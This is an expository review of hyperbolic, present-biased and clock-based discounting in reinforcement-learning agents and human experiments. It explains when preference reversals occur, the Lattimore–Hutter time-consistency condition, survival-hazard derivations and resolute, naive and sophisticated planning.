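# Hyperbolic and present-biased discounting in reinforcement-learning agents: when preference reversals appear, and how discount choices can be audited

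## How agents and people discount the future, and what a preference reversal is

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, normally uses exponential discounting, where each further step of delay shrinks a reward's weight by the same fraction. Psychologists and behavioural economists often use other curves to describe how people and animals discount. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls steeply at first, then slowly. Under present-biased discounting, which economists also call quasi-hyperbolic, the weight drops sharply as soon as a reward is delayed at all, then declines exponentially with further delay.

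Both of these curves predict a familiar change of mind. Someone who intends on Monday to save Friday's pay may spend it when Friday comes, though only the date has changed. A discount curve determines only how an agent weighs rewards at a single moment, so whether an artificial agent that learns or plans with such a curve changes its mind in the same way over many steps also depends on what it does at the next moment. It may keep to its first plan, make a new plan with the delays counted afresh, or take its own later choices into account from the outset. Anyone who has to inspect such an agent therefore also needs to know how much of its discounting shows in its training setup and how much in its behaviour.

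### Rewards, values and the discount factor

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some state (its situation, such as a robot's position in a maze), it takes an action, it receives a reward, which is just a number, and it moves to a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. A stationary policy picks them from the current state alone, without regard to the time. The quantity that the agent tries to make large is the return, the weighted sum of the rewards to come:

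G = d(0)r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step away, and so on. The discount function d(t) is the weight on a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state under a given policy. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for a good policy can simply take the action with the highest Q-value. Below, saying that a program "prefers" something means only that it chooses actions in this way.

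The exponential discount function is

d(t) = γ^t,

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Its weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks: 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The horizon is no cliff. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. What makes this function so convenient is that the return from now equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so an algorithm can work out the value of one state from the values of the states that follow it.

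The hyperbolic discount function, which Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, trace to the psychologist James Mazur, is

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step of delay costs half of the reward's weight, the second a third of what remains, the tenth only an eleventh. The present-biased function is

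d(0) = 1, and d(t) = σγ^t for every t from 1 onwards,

with σ below 1. (Economists write β and δ for σ and γ.) If σ were 1, this would be exponential discounting again. The two non-exponential functions resemble each other over short delays but part company over long ones, as Read and colleagues point out. A hyperbolic agent hardly distinguishes a delay of 1,000 steps from one of 1,001, whereas a present-biased agent goes on discounting at a constant rate, until even a very large reward counts for nearly nothing.

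### Ten, or sixteen one step later

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 10 after D steps and a reward of 16 after D + 1 steps. The table gives the discounted value of each reward for each type of agent, with the reward of 10 listed first.

| D | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | Present-biased, σ = 0.6, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 against 8 | 10 against 15.20 | 10 against 9.12 |
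| 1 | 5 against 5.33 | 9.50 against 14.44 | 5.70 against 8.66 |
| 2 | 3.33 against 4 | 9.03 against 13.72 | 5.42 against 8.23 |

The hyperbolic and present-biased agents both prefer the 16 while both rewards are at least a step away, but take the 10 once it is immediately available. The exponential agent prefers the 16 throughout. Its ranking does not depend on D, because 16γ^(D+1) exceeds 10γ^D exactly when γ exceeds 10/16, or 0.625. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 would take the 10 at every distance, so it would be very impatient but would never reverse its preference.

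A non-exponential discount curve does not produce a switch for every pair of rewards. The hyperbolic agent is indifferent at D = 5/3 − 1/k. If k is below 0.6, this value is negative, and the agent takes the 16 even when the 10 is immediate. For any k, the agent prefers the 16 when D is 2 or more. The present-biased agent switches only if σγ is below 0.625 and γ is above 0.625, and it always switches at the last step, when the 10 becomes immediate.

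Strictly, a preference reversal is a change in the ranking of the same two dated rewards caused only by the passage of time. The table shows one only if its rows describe a single pair of rewards at successive moments and the agent counts delay from its current step (delay-based discounting). If the hyperbolic agent instead counts from a fixed start, rewards due at steps 1 and 2 keep weights of 1/2 and 1/3, and the agent still prefers the 16 when step 1 arrives. When an agent counts delay afresh at each step, only exponential discount functions keep every such ranking fixed. Asking someone to rank a near pair and a distant pair on the same day does not show a reversal, because no time passes between the answers. Predicting one from those answers requires assuming that the person will rank a near pair next month as they do today. Much of the disagreement over the human evidence is about that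 assumption.

### Pigeons

Early animal experiments produced clear results. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six hungry pigeons a choice with the same structure as the one above. Pecking a green key gave two seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds, while pecking a white key gave four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds, so choosing the smaller meal did not make the next trial start sooner. D began at 0.01 seconds. For three birds, the experimenters raised it in stages to 12 seconds and then dropped it back. For the other three, they raised it straight to 12 seconds and then lowered it in stages. They changed D only after the birds' preferences had settled, and the experiment took 320 sessions over eleven months.

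At the start, all six birds preferred the small, immediate meal. As D grew, all six switched to the large meal on most or all trials, each at some D between 0.01 and 8 seconds. When D returned to its first setting, four birds went back to the small meal and two kept choosing the large one every time. One of those two had been through the rising series of delays and the other through the falling series, so the order of the delays does not explain their behavior. No discount function explains it either, because the two birds chose differently when given the same choice as at the start. Habit is one possible explanation.

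The pigeons, though, faced the near choice and the distant choice separately, weeks apart. A peck darkened both keys, so a bird that chose the large meal could not switch when the small one came within reach.

### People who answer on one day

Most human experiments have this form too. The experimenter compares a choice between a sooner and a later sum with the same choice after a front-end delay, an equal wait added to both options. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, gives the example of choosing between $20 now and $50 in three months, then between $20 in a week and $50 in three months and a week. Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994) varied the delays to hypothetical sums of money. Where people had picked the smaller sum, adding a long enough delay to both options reversed their preference. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, by Kirby and Herrnstein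 (1995), 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both delays shortened. Read and colleagues cite an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma in which 82 per cent of respondents took the smaller sum when it was immediate and 37 per cent took it when it was 26 weeks away. In both cases, the larger sum came four weeks after the smaller one.

This is strong evidence about answers given on one day, but weaker evidence that people later change their minds. Read and colleagues give a good counterexample. A boy wants money for his girlfriend's birthday, three weeks from now. He prefers $100 today to $110 in four weeks, but $110 in thirty weeks to $100 in twenty-six. His answers have the hyperbolic pattern, yet he need never revise them, because he cares about having the money by a fixed date. Doubt about payment can have a similar effect. Someone may prefer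 a smaller sum in cash now to a larger post-dated cheque that might not be paid. If both sums come as post-dated cheques, they may be about equally doubtful, so the person might as well wait for the larger one.

Difficulty with the arithmetic may also explain part of the hyperbolic shape. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, paired ordinary questions about delayed money with questions that involved no delay. Instead of valuing $50 in twelve months, for example, people valued an immediate payment of $50 shrunk twelve times, by 4 per cent each time. The right answers are exponential by construction, and any other answer costs people money. People still undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, to much the same degree as with real delays. Fitting the present-biased formula to these answers gave a σ of 0.85, even though preferences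 about time could play no part in the task. In the ordinary delay task, participants who felt sure of their choices discounted nearly exponentially. The problem affects estimates that infer present bias from the shape of a fitted curve, but Enke and colleagues found that it does not affect comparisons with and without a front-end delay.

### People who answer twice

The direct test for a preference reversal is to offer the same person the same dated choice twice, once well ahead and once when the sooner reward is due. Read and van Leeuwen ran a version of this test with snacks in place of the two dated rewards. Respondents chose between fruit and junk food a week in advance and again just before eating. According to the figures that Read and colleagues reprint, 70 of 200 respondents switched from fruit to junk food and only 5 switched the other way. Among people who were hungry on both occasions,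 most wanted junk food from the start and 9 of 50 switched to it, compared with 23 of 50 among people who had eaten on both occasions. Outside the laboratory, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, found substantial inconsistency between advance and immediate choices in two home grocery delivery programmes. About half of the customers accepted an offer to bind themselves to their advance order. The more inconsistent customers were less likely to accept, which suggests that people who reverse often do not expect to.

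Treating fruit as the "larger, later" reward and chocolate as the "smaller, sooner" one is an assumption. Sums of money can be ranked without it, and with money the effect shrinks or disappears. Read and colleagues ran two such experiments. In the first, 128 people made choices on four consecutive Tuesdays between sums such as £20 and £21 a week apart, facing the same dated choices again as the dates drew nearer. Between the most distant choice and the immediate one, there were 86 changes of mind, 44 towards the sooner sum and 42 towards the later. In the second, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five. Three weeks later they had an unannounced chance to choose again, with the $20 certificate now available within the hour. Nineteen switched to the sooner certificate and twenty to the later.

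The same-day pattern also appeared in the first of these experiments. In the opening week, 47 per cent of participants took the smaller sum when it was immediate, against 38 or 39 per cent when it was delayed. This pattern supposedly predicts reversals, yet the same participants did not, on balance, reverse. Earlier longitudinal studies with money had found opposite tendencies. Patients in a substance-abuse programme changed towards the sooner payment 26 times and towards the later one 4 times, while MBA students made 29 changes towards the sooner and 66 towards the later. Read and colleagues suspect that companions influenced both groups, which is plausible but remains a conjecture.

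*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separated the two kinds of evidence for each person. Students in an economics course stated how much they would need to receive a week later to give up $100, first when the $100 was available that day and then when it was four weeks away. Four weeks later, they answered again about the second choice, which had become immediate. If a student's first and second answers are equal, the delay before the $100 does not matter (stationarity). If the second and third are equal, the student kept to the plan (time consistency). If the first and third are equal, the student treats an immediate choice the same way whenever it comes up (time invariance). Predicting reversals from same-day answers requires assuming time invariance. Any two of these equalities imply the third.

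Of 117 students, 56 were time-consistent. Among the other 61, 37 shifted towards the sooner payment, a share that does not differ reliably from half. Twenty-five students gave the same answer to both questions on the first day but changed their minds later. Only three students fully matched the hyperbolic agent in the table: patient about the distant pair, impatient about the near one, and the same at both dates. Five of the 59 students in a second experiment did. A shortage of cash probably explains some of the other inconsistent choices, since 18 of the 37 who shifted towards the sooner payment had at least once refused to wait for any sum on offer. A field experiment in rural Nigeria supports this reading. In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017) had 240 people divide vouchers between a sooner and a later date. While 43.4 per cent violated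 time consistency, only 24.2 per cent also violated stationarity. Those who violated only time consistency had less access to informal credit and had lost more wealth in the meantime.

### Predicting the point of reversal

If the hyperbolic formula describes a person correctly, that person's k should determine where the reversal happens, just as k = 1 puts it between D = 0 and D = 1 in the table. Glautier and colleagues tested this in *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, a registered report, meaning that the researchers committed to a design and an analysis before collecting data. Participants first answered 160 questions about hypothetical sums of up to £1,000 at delays from a week to two years. The researchers used the answers to estimate two discount rates for each person, one for £820 and one for £1,000, because people tend to discount small sums faster than large ones. They then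 tailored new questions to each person. In one pair, the participant chose between £820 after some delay and £1,000 later still, and then between £820 now and £1,000 after the same interval. The delays were in the middle of the range where the formula predicted that person would switch.

Very few of the 107 participants analysed switched, and most chose the £820 both times. In the comparison questions, where the model predicted the larger sum twice or the smaller sum twice, people mostly chose as predicted, so reversals may well have occurred at shorter delays than those tested. The questions used to calibrate the model had an average delay of 4.3 months, while the test questions had an average delay of 54.4 months, so the predictions required a large extrapolation. Even so, the model gives little practical guidance about when to expect a reversal.

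The same experiment shows why it is hard to infer the discount function from behaviour. Exponential discounting can also produce reversals if small and large rewards have separate rates. In the 10-or-16 choice, suppose the agent discounts the 10 with γ = 0.5 and the 16 with γ = 0.6. At D = 0 it compares 10 with 9.6 and takes the 10; at D = 1 it compares 5 with 5.76 and prefers the 16. Glautier and colleagues therefore compared both models, and had to exclude 84 otherwise eligible people for whom the exponential model could not predict a reversal. The two-rate exponential model predicted the later choices better for only 32 of the 107 people, but a single-rate exponential model gave the best fit to all the data together.

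### The size of present bias

Pooled estimates show a slight present bias for money. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles whose participants divided a budget between dates. On average, people were present-biased, but results varied widely between studies and there was a modest tendency to over-report the effect. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimated σ at 0.938 for money (95 per cent interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857).

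Some of the null results for money may come from payments that were not really immediate. *How Soon is Now?*, an experiment with 494 participants in Kenya, found present bias (σ between 0.902 and 0.924) when the money reached people's phones straight after the session, but none when it came at the close of the same business day. Such delays cannot explain every null result, because Read and colleagues delivered their certificates within the hour and still found no present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, however, followed 697 low-income Chinese high school students over time and found strong present bias for both money and food.

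In the 10-or-16 choice, a present-biased agent reverses its preference only if γ is above 0.625 and σγ is below 0.625. At σ = 0.750, that requires a per-step γ between 0.625 and 0.833. At σ = 0.938, the range narrows to between 0.625 and 0.666. An agent with σ = 0.938 and γ = 0.95 therefore takes the 16 however far away the rewards are. It would reverse only if the later reward exceeded the earlier one by between roughly 5 and 12 per cent.

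## Which discount functions make plans change

Whether an agent will abandon its own plans can be calculated from its discount weights, provided we know whether those weights attach to delays or to dates. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explains the difference with the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If the drinker cares how far off the champagne is, its weight will probably rise as September approaches, because under delay-based discounting the weight of a fixed date moves along the discount curve as time passes. If he cares about the date because it is his birthday, the weight is clock-based and is the same in March as in August.

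Discounting by delay and discounting by clock time are easy to confuse because they can be identical at the first decision. Terminology adds to the confusion. In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen treats fixed calendar years, each with its own discount factor, as the key feature of exponential discounting. Under that definition, clock-based schemes of every shape count as exponential in the statement "only exponential discounting is consistent". If exponential means γ^t, as it does here, the statement holds only for agents that discount by delay.

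### Weights that keep their proportions

Let wₙ(t) be the weight that an agent at step n gives to a reward due at step t, counting steps from 1. With delay-based discounting, wₙ(t) = d(t − n). With clock-based discounting, wₙ(t) is the same for every n. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow any weights at all, with a new set at every step, as if the agent's discounting depended on its age. They prove that the agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every step n, there is a single positive number αₙ such that

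wₙ(t) = αₙ w₁(t) for every t from n onwards.

As the agent ages, all the remaining weights may grow or shrink together, but they must keep their proportions.

For one half of the proof, suppose the condition holds and the agent at step n compares the plans still open to it. Each plan's return is αₙ times its return under the step 1 weights. Because αₙ is positive and the same for every plan, the order of the plans doesn't change, so the best plan is still the best.

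For the other half, suppose the agent is time-consistent, and let a and b be two dates, neither before step n. Let the agent choose between a reward x at a and a reward y at b, with x·w₁(a) = y·w₁(b). The agent is indifferent at step 1, and it must also be indifferent at step n. If it preferred x at step n, we could reduce x slightly so that it preferred y at step 1 but still preferred x at step n, which is a change of plan. If it preferred y, we could reduce y in the same way. So x·wₙ(a) = y·wₙ(b), and dividing this by the earlier equation gives wₙ(a)/w₁(a) = wₙ(b)/w₁(b). Since a and b could be any two such dates, this quotient is the same for all of them, and it equals αₙ.

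Strotz's result for delay-based discounting follows from this condition. An agent that discounts by delay has w₁(t) = d(t − 1) and w₂(t) = d(t − 2), so at step 2 the condition becomes d(t − 2) = α₂ d(t − 1). Each weight therefore equals the one before it divided by the same number α₂. Since d(0) = 1, the only delay-based function that satisfies the condition is d(t) = γ^t, with γ = 1/α₂.

Strotz worked in continuous time, with a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period. The consumer's best plan equalises discounted marginal utility (the satisfaction from a little more consumption, multiplied by its discount weight) across all dates. For that plan to remain best when the consumer reconsiders it later, the discount function must fall at the same proportional rate at every delay. For example, the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 must be the same whether the consumer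 is planning in 1956 or in 1957.

We can therefore check whether a discount function can make plans change by seeing whether the ratio of each weight to the one before it is constant. For the hyperbolic function, this ratio rises with every step of delay. For the present-biased function, the first ratio is σγ and all the others are γ, which is why a present-biased agent switches only when a reward becomes immediate.

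Lattimore and Hutter call an agent time-consistent only if its plans hold in every environment. A discount function that fails the condition is therefore certain to change a plan in some situation, but the agent may never meet that situation. For example, the hyperbolic agent with k below 0.6 takes 16 over 10 at any distance, so it never reverses that choice.

Plans can change even when the agent's weights are exponential at each moment, if γ itself changes over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies such agents. Suppose γ is 0.5 at step 1 and 0.9 at step 2, and the agent must choose between 10 at step 2 and 16 at step 3. At step 1 it values these rewards at 5 and 4, so it plans to take the 10. At step 2 it values them at 10 and 14.4, so it reverses its plan in the more patient direction and waits for the 16.

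### What a sliding cut-off can cost

Two of Lattimore and Hutter's examples differ only in when the agent stops valuing rewards. An agent with a fixed lifetime gives full weight to every reward before a set date and none to later ones. It is consistent because its weights are tied to dates. An agent with a constant horizon gives full weight to rewards in the next H steps and none to later ones, so its cut-off moves forward with each step.

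Suppose the second agent, with H = 2, can leave at any step and collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and plans to leave at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and postpones leaving again. It never leaves, so its total reward is zero. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 leaves at the third step with 3/4, as it planned from the start.

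Smaller departures from the condition cause smaller losses. Lattimore and Hutter bound how much value, measured by the weights of step 1, an agent loses by choosing afresh at each step instead of following the plan that was best at step 1. The loss is at most the sum of the differences between successive sets of weights, plus the difference between the first set and the last, up to the point where the remaining rewards hardly matter. Rounding errors in an exponential discount are therefore harmless. But the differences add up, and they construct an environment in which the loss comes close to the bound, so even a slight discrepancy can cause a large loss if it recurs over many steps.

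### Patience that grows with age

Clock-based power discounting gives a reward at step t the weight t^(−β), with β above 1, whatever the current step. It therefore meets the condition with αₙ = 1 for every n, an observation that Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, credit to the 2014 journal version of Lattimore and Hutter's work. Yet the agent becomes more patient as it ages. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, shows this with the closely related weights 1/(t(t + 1)). The total weight from step n onwards is exactly 1/n, and the next n steps hold half of it, so the agent looks about ten steps ahead at step 10 and a thousand steps ahead at step 1,000. For an exponential agent with γ = 0.95, half of the weight always lies within the next 14 steps. Hutter finds the growing horizon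 rather human, since people seldom plan for more years than they have lived.

Under Hutter's weights, the agent's growing patience does not change its plans, because the weight on a reward depends on its date rather than on its delay from the present. A reward at step 1,001 counts for 99.8 per cent of an equal reward at step 1,000, whether the agent is at step 1 or step 1,000. The agent is therefore patient about late rewards from the start, and it grows more patient overall only because the early dates, where it is impatient, pass.

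At step n, the power discounter weights a reward u steps away by (n/(n + u))^β, or 1/(1 + u/n)^β, relative to an immediate reward. When β is close to 1, this is nearly the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + ku) with k = 1/n, so the agent's answers at a single step would be hard to distinguish from a hyperbolic discounter's. Unlike a hyperbolic discounter's k, however, its k falls with age, at exactly the rate needed to keep its plans consistent.

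Clock-based weights also preserve much of the convenient arithmetic of exponential discounting. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a theoretical paper on general learning agents, gives the recursion. If W(t) is the sum of all weights from step t onwards, then

V(t) = [w(t)·r(t) + W(t + 1)·V(t + 1)] / W(t),

taking expectations where the future is uncertain. The value now is an average of the present reward and the next value, in proportions that depend on the step number. An agent that uses this recursion therefore has to know what time it is, and its best policy is generally not stationary. The paper extends its results to consistent sequences that decay faster than a geometric one, which leaves out power discounting.

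### A constant danger of unknown size

Hyperbolic weights can arise from the risk of dying before collecting a reward. Peter Sozou made this argument in his 1998 paper *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, and Fedus, Gelada and colleagues based a learning agent on it in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019).

Suppose an agent cares equally about rewards at all dates but may die before it collects them. A reward it has a 60 per cent chance of collecting is then worth 60 per cent of the same reward now, as *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) illustrates. The agent's discount function is therefore its survival curve. With a known, constant hazard rate λ, the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a risk of dying of about 1 per cent per step.

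Now let the hazard be constant but unknown. Before the first step, the agent gives each possible λ the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). This is an exponential distribution with mean k, in which low hazards are the most likely. The agent's chance of surviving t steps is the average of e^(−λt) over this distribution:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic discount function, and k is the expected hazard. The curve flattens because an agent that has survived a long time probably faces a low hazard, so one more step adds little risk.

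The exact shape of the discount curve depends on the prior over the hazard rate. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, average over a gamma distribution, a more flexible family with shape parameter m, and obtain (1 + kt/m)^(−m). When m = 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola. As m grows, the agent becomes more certain of the hazard rate and the curve approaches an exponential.

### After surviving t steps

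These weights hold before the first step. Once the agent has survived t steps it has learned something about λ, since survival is more likely at low hazards. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by e^(−λt), and the product is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + t)). The result is again an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt). Putting the new mean into the hyperbolic formula gives the chance of surviving a further u steps:

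1 / (1 + ku/(1 + kt)) = (1 + kt) / (1 + k(t + u)).

The table describes an agent with k = 1 that can choose, at each of several moments, between a reward of 10 immediately and 16 one step later. The last column shows an agent that doesn't update on having survived so far and uses the original prior for every choice.

| Steps survived | Expected hazard after updating | Weight of a reward one step away | Updating agent compares | Resetting agent compares |
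|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 10 with 8 | 10 with 8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 10 with 10.67 | 10 with 8 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 10 with 12 | 10 with 8 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 10/11 | 10 with 14.55 | 10 with 8 |

At the start, the reward of 10 due at step 1 is worth 5 to both agents and the reward of 16 due at step 2 is worth 5.33, so both plan to wait for the 16. At step 1, the updating agent still waits, because it now values the rewards at 10 and 10.67. Both values have doubled because the agent has survived a step that it had an even chance of surviving. The resetting agent values the rewards at 10 and 8, so it takes the 10.

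The updating agent satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition because, after t steps, its weight on a reward due at date T is S(T)/S(t), and the divisor S(t) is the same for every T. This does not depend on the exponential prior. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans under any pattern of hazards, provided that any discounting beyond the risk itself is exponential. The updating agent is a clock-based discounter. With the exponential prior, its weight on each date T is proportional to 1/(1 + kT), which is power discounting with β = 1 and a shifted starting point.

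Restarting the hyperbola at every step would be unjustified even if the hazard changed from step to step. If each step's hazard were drawn independently from the same prior, the chance of surviving t steps would be (1/(1 + k))^t, and the agent should discount exponentially. Returning to the prior is right only when the agent has entered a situation about which its survival so far carries no information. In the model of Fedus and colleagues, a new episode is such a situation, because the environment draws one hazard at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end. Within an episode, an agent that restarts the hyperbola at every step ignores the evidence its survival provides about the hazard.

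### The claim that hyperbolic discounting is rational

Fedus and colleagues use Sozou's derivation to argue that preference reversals, which might look irrational, can be reasonable. In their example, a stranger offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. The choice depends on doubt about whether the stranger will pay, as with a post-dated cheque, but a promise that has already held for a year will probably hold for one more day.

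That reasoning can justify waiting for the larger sum when both are distant but not when both are near. It does not justify changing one's mind when the year is up. Halevy describes a simple case, with numbers added here for illustration. Suppose some people always keep their promises to pay, the rest never do, and 60 per cent are the kind who always pay. An offer of 10 in the hand beats a promise of 16 tomorrow, which is worth 9.6. If both sums are promised for next month, a day apart, they are worth 6 and 9.6, so the 16 wins. If the 10 is available when next month comes, the promiser must be someone who always pays. The 16 is then certain, and there is even less reason to give it up, because the risk that justified the discount has gone. An agent that updates in this way would show the hyperbolic pattern in answers given on the same day but would not reverse its choice later. Read and colleagues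 found roughly this pattern with money.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object to Sozou's account on the same ground. They point out that the literature uses "hyperbolic discounting" both for the same-day pattern and for true reversals, and that Sozou's model yields only the same-day pattern. In their example, a taxpayer plans in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, but is tempted to postpone when April comes. They add that Sozou's model predicts "just the opposite", because the task has not gone away by April, so the taxpayer should lower the estimated hazard and become more resolved. This last claim goes too far, because the taxpayer could already work out in February how likely the task would be to disappear by 15 April if it was still there on 1 April. The same probability applies when 1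 April arrives, so the resolve should neither weaken nor grow.

The argument from uncertainty also depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Surviving gives an agent evidence about its risk of dying, but not about how much it ought to care about the future. The forum post *Hyperbolic discounting is rational* takes its title from a paper by Doyne Farmer and John Geanakoplos that starts from uncertain future discount rates. If those are interest rates that the agent can observe over time, it can update on them. But if no experience could confirm or rule out the rates, and the agent averages over them afresh each year, it is resetting its prior. Halevy notes, following Omar Azfar, that a calculation of this type by the economist Martin Weitzman leads to inconsistent choices, even though the mathematics is much like Sozou's.

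According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in people and animals. Hyperbolic discounting also requires a hazard that falls over time, but human mortality rises with age after childhood. Halevy argues that the perceived hazard can still fall, because people do not know how frail they are, and what they learn by surviving can outweigh the effect of ageing. The gap in discount rates is harder to explain without counting broken promises and other losses as "deaths", as Halevy does.

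A hyperbolic curve can be a rational response to danger when the agent first adopts it, but it is not rational to restart the curve at every step as if nothing had happened. Callender (2021) uses the term "Standard Model" for the position that rationality requires an exponential discount function. If that requirement rests on consistency, it applies only to delay-based discounting, since the updating agent and the power discounter are both consistent without discounting exponentially.

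### Switches that are not reversals

Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as specifying an action for every possible history, so a complete plan already covers how the agent will respond to different outcomes. An agent reverses only when it departs from what its earlier plan prescribed for the history that occurred, so its behaviour can change noticeably without a reversal.

An agent that seems to become more patient may have planned its choices from the start. For example, an agent with Hutter's weights, 1/(t(t + 1)), might get a new choice at every step between a reward of 10 at once and 16 a step later. At step 1, it plans to take the 10 at steps 1, 2 and 3 and to wait for the 16 from step 4 onwards, and it then follows that plan.

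Lamont and colleagues simulated a similar choice, with less clear results. Their agent could collect 4 at nearly every step or work towards a reward of 1,000 that took six steps to reach. Under power discounting with β = 1.01, it took the small rewards for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, and finally went only for the large one. The researchers detected no inconsistent action, but the agent planned only seven steps ahead and they compared each action only with the previous step's plan, so the run does not show that the agent foresaw the switch. By the paper's formula, the 1,000 is worth about 164 at step 1, while six rewards of 4 are together worth less than 10. An exact planner would have gone for the large reward immediately, so something other than the discounting must have caused the delay, possibly the approximate search.

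New information can also make an agent switch to a smaller, earlier reward, which can look like temptation. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, while crows may eat the fruit at any time. Suppose the crows stay away at each step with probability 0.6, so the bird should discount exponentially with γ = 0.6. The raspberries are worth 10 and ripen at step 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise at step 2. The blackberries are worth 12 and ripen at step 1 with probability 0.3, at step 2 with probability 0.3, and otherwise at step 3. At the start, the expected discounted value is 4.32 for the raspberries and 4.49 for the blackberries, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither crop is ripe at step 1, the values become 6 and 5.55, and the bird should move to the raspberries.

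The bird switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both came closer, yet it discounts exponentially and gains by switching. Finding no ripe fruit at step 1 lowered the expected value of both bushes, but it lowered the blackberries' value more, because more of that value came from the chance of an early crop. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution may have turned this sensible response into an urge to switch. An animal with that urge would also switch when the dates are certain and it learns nothing by waiting, which would be a real preference reversal.

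Finally, the reward itself may grow while the agent waits. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a reward that grows in proportion to time and an agent that discounts it exponentially at rate ρ. Seen from time t, collecting at time T is worth T·e^(−ρ(T − t)), up to a constant. The reward's proportional growth rate is 1/T, which declines over time. The agent gains by waiting as long as 1/T exceeds ρ, so the best time to collect is 1/ρ, or time 20 when ρ = 0.05. An agent that starts at time 5 or time 15 waits until 20, and one that starts at 25 collects at once.

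Suppose this agent can collect now or five units later. At time 5 it compares 5 with 7.79 and waits. At time 25 it compares 25 with 23.36 and collects. These choices concern different pairs of dates, and the agent never changes its ranking of any one pair, so this is not a preference reversal, although Tannira and Bettencourt call it one. The agent appears to lose patience only because the reward no longer grows fast enough to be worth the wait. As they point out, slower growth in a reward has the same effect on behaviour as faster discounting, so an observer who does not know how the reward grows cannot tell the two apart.

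## Three ways an agent can handle its own future changes of mind

When an agent's ranking of its options changes as time passes, its discount function does not determine which ranking it acts on. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three types of policy for handling this conflict. A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. A naive agent makes a new best plan at every step and wrongly expects to follow it. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices and does the best it can given them.

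### A gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the three types with an agent that can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, which is worth 0 and ends the episode. If it buys the membership, it chooses at the next step between exercising, for −16, and going home. If it exercises, it enjoys the result one step later, for 30. The agent is hyperbolic with k = 1, so the weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, the full plan is worth

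−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Going home immediately is worth 0, and buying the membership without using it is worth −1, so the full plan is best. Once the agent has bought the membership, the −1 is in the past and the other two rewards are each a step closer. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

while going home is still worth 0.

The resolute agent keeps using the weights it had at the start. At the second step it values exercising at −8 + 10 = 2, so it exercises. The naive agent buys the membership because its best plan begins that way, then makes a new plan and goes home. It ends up with the outcome it ranked last at the start. The sophisticated agent works backwards. It predicts that it would go home at the second step, so buying would only leave it 1 worse off, and it never buys.

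Only the naive agent visibly changes its mind. The sophisticated agent would change its ranking in the same way, but it avoids the situation in which the change would show.

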